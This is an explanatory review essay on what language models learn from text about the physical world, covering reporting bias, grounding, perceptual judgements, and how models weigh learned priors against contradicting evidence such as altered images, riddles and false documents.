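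Correct answers can mislead for the same reason, so Li and colleagues also wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a word or two. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry is replaced with a lamp that is not. A model that takes the weight into account should change its answer. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the unstated requirement almost every time it applied, but also followed it in 18% of trials where it did not apply. GPT-5.4 did so in 31% of such trials, compared with about 10% for human raters, whose ratings had helped to select the scenarios. Models most often missed requirements that something be present, such as the car when it is getting new tyres. When asked whether to walk across the street to have the tyres fitted, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. These results are from July 2026 and do not cover models released since.

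### What captions leave out

Images supply some of what writers omit, but a model that learns to connect images with words still depends on what people write about the images. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched LAION, a set of about two billion captioned web images, for language about position, number, time and absence. They checked samples by hand to exclude phrases such as "right of way". Only about 0.1% of captions described where things were in relation to each other and another 0.1% described something that was absent, while 3.2% contained the word "black".

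OpenCLIP models, which learn from LAION to match images with captions, scored between 26% and 31% on questions about position, where guessing would give 25%. On captions containing "not", they scored well below chance because they tended to ignore the word. Across 32 versions, more data and computation did not help with position or time and barely helped with negation. Adding translated captions from other languages did not fix the problem either.

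To find out why captions rarely mention what is absent from a photograph or what happened before or after it, Kamath and colleagues gave people the same 100 photographs with different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a widely used set of captioned images, 2% of captions mentioned something absent and 2% mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. So people could easily have described them but had seen no reason to. Asking only for longer captions produced more of what people already tended to include. Captions written by GPT-4 had similar gaps, which matters because developers increasingly train models on machine-written text.

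The title's claim about scale is broader than the evidence, which comes mostly from OpenCLIP models. Some commercial models from 2024 did far better, with Gemini 1.5 Flash scoring 98.5% on position. Their developers have not published the training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from captions that describe position. Negation remained hard, with a top score of 64.7% from OpenAI's o1.

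### Rare in the world and rare in text

Plane crashes are rare, but people often write about them, so a model may expect too many. It is likely to make the opposite error with the founding date of a small village, giving too little probability to the correct date because the date seldom appears in writing.

*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) demonstrates the second error under controlled conditions. The researchers trained a model on natural text and treated its output as an artificial language, so they could calculate the exact probability of every sequence in it. They then trained new models on that output. The new models underestimated the probability of sequences from the artificial language, especially rare ones, and overestimated the probability of badly formed sequences. So even if writers reported things in proportion to how often they happen,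 a model could still underestimate the rare ones.

Researchers used to think models did poorly on rare facts mainly because they lacked the capacity to store them. The Wikipedia tests described in the previous section suggest that the best models now store most of these facts but have trouble recalling them. Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning helps most with rare facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for facts from the least-viewed pages and 11.3 points for those from the most-viewed, narrowing the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. All of these facts came from Wikipedia, so the study does not show how well models store facts that appear only in a local newspaper or a single technical manual.

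### Uneven coverage of genres, places and periods

How likely an event is to be written about also depends on the genre. Shwartz and Choi found that BERT, trained partly on Wikipedia, overestimated how often people die, perhaps because so many encyclopedia entries are about dead people. RoBERTa, trained on web text, overestimated newsworthy events such as murders and arrests. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compared a crowd-sourced list of film deaths with US mortality statistics for the ten leading causes of death. Films greatly over-represented suicide and, to a lesser degree, accidents. If a model is trained on several genres, its expectations will depend on the mix and on which genre the prompt resembles.

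News coverage varies by place. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites Eisensee and Strömberg's finding that a disaster in Africa must kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in US media. Such differences could partly reflect where disasters happen, so *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) compared German news about landslides with two international databases. The news over-reported landslides in Southern and Western Europe and under-reported those in South-Eastern Asia. Coverage also depends on who the victims are. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) describes a study of Afghanistan in 2009, which found signs that killings of political figures were more likely to be reported than killings of unknown citizens.

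These studies measured news coverage and did not test language models. The formula for the sheep predicts that a model that learned about landslides mostly from such reports would overestimate how many occur in Europe. But a model's training text may also include articles about the bias or the databases themselves, which could help it give a better answer when someone asks for actual rates.

Text about the distant past is mostly about people someone thought worth recording. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a story from Douglas Lenat, who led Cyc, a project to build a database of common sense by hand. The system once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it had information about from that time was.

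## What text can teach about the physical world

A model trained only on text would have only words to learn from even if people wrote down everything they know. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists disagree about how much that matters. Much of the disagreement is about *grounding*, a link between words and what they refer to, made through perception or action. A child who hears "dog" while looking at a dog gets such a link, while such a model gets only the word and the words around it.

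### The case against learning from words alone

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each unfamiliar symbol is defined only by more unfamiliar symbols. A person who already speaks another language might decipher the dictionary, because they know what the world is like and what people tend to say about it. Harnad thinks someone with no first language could never decipher it.

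Thirty years later, in *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) applied this argument to language models. They define meaning as a set of pairs, each joining an expression to something a speaker can intend by it. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with a wish about an actual window. Training text contains the expressions but not the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text can teach a model how to match them.

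Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, though it has never seen anything on land. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it falls back on "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller described the same emergency to GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

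Current assistants give practical advice about bears, but this is limited evidence of what text alone can teach, because the web is full of such advice and developers now train these systems on images and scored tasks as well as text. Bender and Koller's claim about meaning follows almost directly from their definition, so no experiment will refute it. They also predict that a system trained only on text will fail any sensitive enough test of whether it can connect words to the world, and researchers can check how far that is true.

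### The reply that writers have already perceived the world

The people who wrote the training text could see, hear and touch things, and what they perceived affected which words they put together. The review *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* gives the example of "whale" and "dolphin", which often appear near "ocean" and hardly ever near "balcony". If the relations between words match the relations between things, a model can learn the structure of the world without perceiving it.

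Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, compare a text-trained model to someone lost in the woods, who knows which way is south as soon as they find out which way is north. On this view, the model may need only a few links to the world, because its other words are already in the right places relative to those few.

People blind from birth are the best evidence that language can teach a lot about things a person has never perceived. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. They can also reason about why things have the colours they do. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites evidence that blind and sighted adults judge the similarity of visual words, such as "sparkle" and "glimpse", almost identically.

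*Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of manufactured objects whose colour has no function. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people who lost their sight early think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

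*Embodied language of emotions* tested more directly whether blind people rely on language. It compared the links people make between emotions and parts of the body with those in a model built from Italian text. The correlation was 0.38 for people blind from birth and 0.29 for sighted people, so the blind participants' answers were closer to the text. But the groups' answers correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.79 or more, so simple word statistics captured only a small part of what the groups had in common.

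Blind people are also a poor stand-in for language models, because they can pick things up, feel how warm they are and hear them fall. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* treats touch as a possible source of what blind people know about objects, though touch can't explain what they know about animals that people never touch. Their knowledge of colour therefore shows how much language can teach someone who lacks only sight, whereas a model trained only on text has no senses at all.

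### Colour, direction and maps

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT and two similar models, all trained only on text, had similar representations for words that name similar-looking colours. They compared the models' representations of 18 common colour words with a colour space in which the distance between two points corresponds to how different the colours look to people. The match was modest. BERT's rank correlation reached 0.26 when it received the words in sentences, and the correlations stopped being significant when the researchers shuffled the colours. fastText, a much simpler program that learns one fixed list of numbers for each word, reached 0.23. Some of the structure of colour can therefore be learned from little more than which words appear together.

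Patel and Pavlick tested whether a model could use such structure. They described small worlds to GPT-2 and GPT-3 as grids of zeros containing a single 1, and labeled each grid with the position of the 1, such as "northeast". The prompt covered some directions, such as north and east, and they tested the models on others, such as south and west. GPT-3 named the right direction 30% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing among the eight directions, and no version of GPT-2 did better than guessing.

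GPT-3 might have memorized similar grids from the web, so the researchers also rotated the worlds. In one version, "north" meant east and every other direction turned with it. GPT-3 did just as well (29%). When they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed the relations between directions, it scored 8%. The pattern was similar in a test with colour names and the numerical codes computers use for colours. Under fairly lenient scoring, GPT-3 scored 23% in the original world, 21% in the rotated ones and 11% in the random one.

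The results from the rotated worlds support both sides of the debate. GPT-3 had learned how the directions relate to each other, as the reply to Bender and Koller predicts. But it used a false north as easily as the true one, so at least in this test, the examples in the prompt tied the word to a particular direction, and the text it was trained on did not. Those examples were also text, so the experiment shows that a model can connect one set of symbols to another from a few cases, which is easier than connecting words to what a camera records.

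The evidence is stronger for geography. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 and fitted a probe, a linear formula that turns the model's internal state into a latitude and longitude. With the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variation in position among places it had not been fitted on. Similar probes explained 84% of the variation in when historical figures died, but only 36% of the variation in position among locations within New York City, which are mostly obscure.

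A probe could score well by learning only which country each place is in and putting every place at its country's centre. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Leaving countries out raised the error from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for random placement. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates.

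Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated part of this work with fixed word vectors instead of Llama-2. These vectors record only which words tend to appear together, but they still explained 50–59% of the variation in position. Llama-2 did better mostly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century. No method ordered things well within a country or century. Vectors built for individual Wikipedia articles closed most of the remaining gap. Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe does not show that a model has built a map. That seems right, but the result also shows how much geography ordinary word use contains. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, recovered meaningful chronological and geographic order without training a probe, so the structure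 does not come only from fitting one.

### How things look, sound and taste

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) had GPT models rate how similar two stimuli are from written descriptions alone. A colour, for example, appeared as a code such as #FF0000. Each prompt included three example ratings from people. The table gives the best correlation with human judgements that any model achieved.

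| Type of stimulus | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Colour | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about consonants and pitch about as well as people agreed with each other. When the researchers split their human participants into two groups, the groups' ratings of consonants correlated at only 0.46. The models also rated notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners do.

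GPT-4 explained its pitch ratings by mentioning octaves and frequency ratios, which it could have learned from any book on music theory. The numerical scales for pitch, loudness and colour also help, because a model given two numbers can work out how far apart they are, while the taste of quinine has no standard code. High scores in this study show that a model can predict what people will say about their perceptions, which is useful in itself, but some of the success probably comes from written theories of perception.

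GPT-4 was less accurate about where one colour stops and another begins. When it was asked to name 330 colour samples from a list of 15 names, it chose "turquoise" as the main name for 46 samples, while people chose it for 15. Russian has separate basic words for darker and lighter blue. GPT-4 used both words when tested in Russian, but put the boundary between them in a different place than Russian speakers did.

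### Why comparisons are easier than quantities

Harnad's 1990 paper can help explain these errors. It distinguishes discrimination, a relative judgment of how alike two things are, from identification, an absolute judgment of what something is. A person can see that two animals look alike without knowing that either is a horse.

Text is rich in relative information. For example, every word that often appears with both "whale" and "dolphin" is evidence that they are alike. But relative information alone can't fix an absolute value. The word counts that Karkada and colleagues used to explain the circle of months depend only on the gaps between months, so they would be the same if every month moved along by three. Those counts can't establish where the year starts, but plenty of other text gives that information.

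Weight is harder to learn from text. Comparisons such as "a brick is heavier than a sponge" would all still be true if everything weighed twice as much. Catalogues list weights in kilograms, but few people write down the weight of a hair dryer. "She lifted it with one hand" indicates an object's weight only to a reader who has some idea of how much a hand can lift.

Older text-only models could fail even at comparisons. *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 654 statements about which of two household objects is heavier, where each pair differed by more than a pound. OPT-175B, a text-only model from 2022, was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. It scored 60% on temperature and 57% on hardness, but 85% on what objects are made of. This may be because people often write "wooden spoon" but have little reason to write that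 a toaster is heavier than one. The test compared the probabilities a model gave to a true and a false sentence, so it may have missed knowledge the model could have used if it had been able to reason first.

What an object can be used for depends on several physical quantities at once. Whether a book can hold a door open, for example, depends on its weight, its friction with the floor and how hard the door pushes. Text records the usual solutions, such as doorstops, but rarely the forces involved, because people seldom measure them. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, make a similar point about the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". To carry it out, a system must know where the cup is, whether it is within reach and how to grip it without breaking it, none of which the request specifies.

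### What models miss about the body

The broadest comparison of models with people is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*). It compared ratings of about 4,442 words by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini with existing ratings from thousands of people. Seven of the scales covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, which are not tied to a particular sense or movement. Six measured how much people experience something through each sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of different parts of the body.

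For each model and scale, the researchers compared how well the model agreed with individual people with how well people agreed with each other. In 16 of 28 cases on the general scales, they found no evidence that the model did worse than people. The same was true in only 4 of 24 cases on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily action. They suggest that the results were weakest for bodily action because people describe movements less often than sights, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

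GPT-4 had all six successes on the senses and bodily action. On bodily action, GPT-3.5 fell short of human agreement by up to 1.8 standard deviations, while GPT-4 fell short by at most 0.4 and did better than a typical person on actions of the hand and arm. A model can do this because its ratings may resemble an average of many people's. When the researchers compared the whole pattern of relations between words, the OpenAI models still did worst on bodily action. Even so, the paper's title describes the older models much better than it describes GPT-4.

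### What training on images adds

Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 learned from images as well as text. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely related to vision. This relation accounted for about 70% of the variation in its improvement across the 18 scales. Touch improved too, perhaps because people can often see how something would feel. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI has not published. Gemini also learned from images, but it did not match people on any of the senses. Between PaLM and Gemini, the relation to vision accounted for only 26% of the variation.

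The 2023 test of household objects included a better-controlled comparison. Li, Xu and colleagues trained three small models from scratch on the same captions, and only one, a version of CLIP, was also trained on the pictures. It scored 67% on weight, while the other two scored 50% and 51%. It also did better on temperature and hardness. BLIP, a larger model that had been trained on images, reached 84% on weight. Photographs show an object's size and material, which are good clues to its weight. BLIP scored only 57% on hardness, no better than OPT-175B.

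Images add less where models already learn well from text. GPT-4's correlation with people's colour judgements was 0.15 higher than the average of the older GPT models, but its gains were similar (0.16) on pitch and taste, which images don't convey. Marjieh and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to better training on text. Training on captioned images also leaves gaps, because captions seldom mention where things are in relation to each other.

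### Where current models stand

Several of the older limits no longer hold. In 2022, large models overtook simple phrase counts on the usual colours of objects, and GPT-4's ratings matched people's on vision and touch. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) likewise found that the larger GPT models rate the role of each sense much as people do. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4's ratings of how closely people associate concepts with 71 colours correlated strongly with people's ratings. The 50% score on weight comes from a 2022 model and doesn't show how language models in general perform.

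Models still differ from people in what they bring up without being asked. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same instructions that psychologists had given to people. The task was to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into perception and movement, feelings and internal states, social matters, and word associations. They then checked whether models and people used each category for the same words.

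No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Models gave more word associations than people and mentioned feelings less. They mentioned perception and movement about as often as people did, but for different words. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and models trained on images did not close the gap either. Yet when models rated words directly on scales such as colour or taste, the best correlation was only about 0.1 below the human level, and larger models did better. So the models mostly have the information but do not draw on it the way people do, which is similar to what happened with the car-wash question.

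Pezzulo and colleagues think this has to do with the order of learning. Animals first learn what happens when they act, and humans later attach language to that knowledge. Developers of current AI systems mostly start with language and then add images and actions, using data that people selected rather than data the system gathered by acting. None of the studies above compares otherwise identical models trained in the two orders, so the effect of the order is still a guess.

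## When expectation outweighs the evidence in front of the model

A model often receives evidence that conflicts with what it learned in training. A photograph may show a dog with five legs, or a document may name the wrong director for a famous film. Sometimes the model should keep its original answer, because pictures can be unclear and documents can be wrong. The right choice depends on how unlikely the claim was to begin with and how strong the evidence for it is.

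### Weighing a prior against evidence

Bayes' rule combines these two things. In its odds form, it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare two possibilities before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one possibility than under the other.

Suppose the prior odds that a dog has five legs are 1 to 10,000, and a picture of it is 100 times more likely if it has five legs than if it has four. The posterior odds are 1/10,000 × 100 = 1/100, or 100 to 1 against, so someone who seems to see five legs should still conclude that one of them is probably a tail or a shadow. A sharp photograph from a good angle might be a million times more likely if the dog has five legs, which would make the odds 100 to 1 in favour.

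The prior also depends on the situation. Five-legged dogs are rare, but they are probably less rare in pictures that come with the question "How many legs does this dog have?" If 1 in 50 of those pictures showed a fifth leg, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 would give odds of about 2 to 1 in favour of a fifth leg.

Bayes' rule is a standard for judging a model's answers and doesn't describe how the model produces them. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found that models' confidence responded roughly as the rule requires when the evidence was true, but not when they were given other kinds of evidence.

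### Counting legs and stripes

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on altered pictures of familiar things. The models answered every question about the original pictures correctly. When an animal had an extra leg, they counted its legs correctly 2.1% of the time. They averaged 17% accuracy across seven kinds of altered image, including logos, flags and chessboards. About 76% of their answers matched what the researchers had predicted from prior knowledge or the surrounding pattern, such as three stripes for an Adidas logo that had four.

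A simple classifier could recover the number of legs with 95% accuracy from the output of the vision encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into numbers, so the models were not simply unable to see the difference. Removing the background also raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%. But some images were also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% in limited time.

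*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used easier images: 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, mostly with small counts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, though these figures come from majority votes among 25 people, which hide individual mistakes. When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual count 77% of the time. They were especially bad at detecting missing parts. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right.

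The newer test is easier and offers four answers to choose from, so the rise from 17% to 49.5% does not measure progress. Neither study settles how well the strongest reasoning models do. Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for their main results, and turning it on in four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 percentage points. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer and then fell, perhaps partly because models reason longest about the images they find hardest. When OpenAI's o4-mini could use tools to crop and enlarge the image, its accuracy kept rising the longer it worked, but it used the tools on only 30% of questions.

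It is unclear how much of this bias comes from text. In the 2025 test, adding a subject's name to an altered picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. In the 2026 test, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so recognizing the parrot in the picture was apparently enough to trigger the bias. The bias could also come from pictures, since models train on those too, and almost all pictures of dogs show them with four legs.

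### Answers that are improbable as text

A language model can also favour an answer because it reads like ordinary writing. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) showed this with tasks that have only one correct answer. In one, GPT-4 had to decode a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. In another, GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, and its accuracy was 97% when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not.

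Bayes' rule suggests why. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output)

A model that had mastered the cipher would rule out every message except the right one, so it would not matter how ordinary the message was. A model that knows the cipher imperfectly leaves several messages possible, and the more ordinary ones then have an advantage. For example, GPT-4 was given a message in a rarer cipher that moves letters 12 places. The correct decoding was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," a fluent sentence that gave no sign of the model's uncertainty about the cipher.

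Reasoning reduced this effect but did not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It did much better than earlier models on unusual tasks, scoring 99.9% at forming acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first, but it used far more reasoning tokens than for ordinary acronyms. In a newer model, the same bias could therefore appear mainly as longer reasoning.

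Models can favour some answers over others even when the input gives no reason to. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which of 26 shifts had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, but each model favoured some over others.

### Familiar tasks with new rules

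In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100, not 89 as in base 10. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks in this way. In other tasks, models wrote code for a version of Python that counts from 1 instead of 0 and judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. To check that a model understood a new rule, the researchers asked simpler questions, such as which number follows another in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but did consistently worse on the tasks under the new rules than under the usual ones.

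Models could do better under a common rule than under one closer to the usual rule. They added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. They mostly did better than chance under the new rules, and those that did best on the usual tasks also tended to do best on the changed ones, so they were not just reciting answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some changed tasks may be harder in themselves, such as addition in base 11, which needs an extra digit.

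Reinforcement learning does not necessarily solve the problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that the scores of two small models trained this way fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0% when problems contradicted what they had learned. Some evidence suggests that reasoning helps newer models. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict how software will behave after someone changes its rules. In a preliminary trial with DeepSeek V4-Flash, turning reasoning on raised accuracy from 54.1% to 78.4% on the steps where the change had an effect, but there were only 37 such steps.

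Unfamiliar material can be harder for a model even when it contradicts nothing the model has learned. *MemoReason* (2026) separates the effects of unfamiliarity and contradiction by replacing different proportions of the real names in documents with invented ones. As the proportion rose towards half, accuracy fell for every model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. It partly recovered when all the names were invented. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, accuracy should have been lowest at that point. This pattern suggests that the remaining real names led the models to recall facts that conflicted with the document.

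### Riddles without the trick

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The trick is that his horse is called Sunday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in 30 riddles to remove the trick. In their version of this one, the cowboy rides out on Monday. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 100 people.

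| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 91% of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. To test whether memorization was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue. The more closely a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memorized answers interfered with solving the altered riddles.

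The comparison with people is less convincing. When a person already knew a riddle, the researchers excluded their answer, but the models knew many of the riddles. Someone who had heard the cowboy riddle many times might also answer too quickly. A few of the altered versions still invite a joke, such as "What do you call a fly with wings?", although the researchers accepted any answer that made sense. Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted to most of the altered riddles, so models don't always make this mistake. None of the nine models used extended reasoning.

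Earlier work gives mixed evidence on whether reasoning would have helped. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants, and prompts that asked for structured reasoning narrowed the gap. But *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a case where reasoning led a model to the wrong answer. The puzzle was a version of Fibonacci's rabbit-breeding problem in which the first pair was "permanently infertile". A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population would never grow. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci numbers.

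Error rates on altered puzzles also depend on how researchers choose the puzzles. Puzzle writers for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) were told to check that large models still gave the old answer, and to try another change if the models did not. This is a good way to find errors, but it exaggerates how often models fail on altered puzzles in general.

### Accepting a false document

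Models can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a correct answer too easily. Earlier studies seemed to disagree about how often models give up their stored answers. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time when a passage contradicted it, while in 2024, Xie and colleagues found that models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to the passages. Longpre's team had replaced a name in a passage whose other details still fitted the original name, while Xie's passages were fluent arguments for the false answer.

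Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 facts, such as who directed a film, by putting one false sentence before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered first and then saw the sentence presented as a new source that disagreed, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second setting, models followed the false sentence less often for famous facts than for obscure ones, which is appropriate if they had better reason to be sure of the famous ones. Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 84.6% of the most obscure facts and 53.8% of the most famous. When the sentence appeared alone, fame made little difference for the other four models.

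A single sentence should not usually overturn an answer the model is confident in. Suppose a model is 99% sure of its stored answer, and a document gives a different one. If the source is right 95% of the time and there are only two possible answers, the likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19. The odds that the document is right rise from 1/99 to 19/99, a probability of about 16%, so the model should become less certain but keep its answer.

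However, the prompt gave a statement followed by a question about it, which the models may have treated as a reading exercise, where the right answer is whatever the text states. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence in only 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. So frequent agreement with a document does not show that a model believes it. Following a false sentence is also reasonable when a model has not learned the answer, which may have been the case for many of the obscure facts. But a model that has learned the answer, has been told to use its own knowledge and still repeats the document is making a mistake.

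In some other results, the models' behavior is harder to defend. Jeripity Venkata cites a study in which, in over 60% of cases, six models disregarded what they had learned when an unrelated passage came before the question. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least persuasive about facts that change over time or that people dispute. Resistance may make sense for a disputed fact, but the stored answer to a question about a changing fact, such as who holds an office or today's date, is more likely to be out of date, so a model should give more weight to a recent document.

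No fixed rule for choosing between a stored fact and a supplied document can handle all of these cases. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes that a system state how much it trusts a document before using it, and include both the stored and the supplied fact in its answer. Adjusting the model's internals may not be a simple alternative. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that the components that promote stored facts and those that promote the document can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

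### Telling a sensible prior from a failure

Relying on a strong prior can be the best policy on ordinary inputs. If 1 in 10,000 dogs in pictures has five legs, a model that always answers "four" makes one mistake in 10,000 pictures. A model that counts the legs but miscounts 1 picture in 100 makes about 100. Training on ordinary pictures therefore rewards a model for answering "four" without counting.

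Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar defence of the riddle errors, which is that it may be rational to look for a trick because most questions that sound like riddles have one. They reply that, whatever one calls this behaviour, the models are not checking whether the question needs a trick. That describes the error but does not show that the models weighed the evidence badly. A better reply is that text leaves much less room for doubt than a picture. What looks like a fifth leg might be a shadow, but the word "Monday" reaches the model exactly as the user typed it. Unless the user made a mistake, the word rules out the usual answer.

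Researchers can test the defence by changing the prior or the evidence and checking whether the answers change as they should. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. If that warning raised the prior odds of a fifth leg from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the picture in the first example would then raise them to 10 to 1 in favour. In the experiment, average accuracy rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%. A justified belief about real animals cannot explain so small a rise, because the warning made that belief largely irrelevant.

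The researchers also made 14 open models attend more to the parts they had to count, without giving them new information. This raised accuracy by 3.3 points, which suggests that the models had been underusing evidence they already had. The gain was small, so lack of attention probably explains only part of the problem. The same kind of test could help when a model mistakes a real computer system for a simulation.

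It is easiest to judge a model when the correct probability is known. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained very small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In one version, a key opens a normal chest 80% of the time, but 5% of chests have a changed lock that only another tool, such as a hammer, can open. A failed attempt with the key is five times likelier if the lock has changed, so each failure multiplies the odds by five:

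| Failures with the key | Odds that the lock has changed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 5 to 19 | 21% |
| 2 | 25 to 19 | 57% |
| 3 | 125 to 19 | 87% |

The scripted player in the training games switched to the hammer with these probabilities. The trained models gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly the correct values. So a model trained only to predict text can weigh a prior against evidence very well if its training data includes examples of doing so.

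Switching to the hammer becomes the better choice once its probability passes about 44%, so the best strategy is to try the key twice and then use the hammer. After reinforcement learning that rewarded winning, the models gave the hammer 10% after one failure and 77% after two. These figures match the best decisions more closely, although they are further from the correct probabilities. A model that answers confidently on uncertain evidence may therefore be choosing well even though its confidence is wrong.

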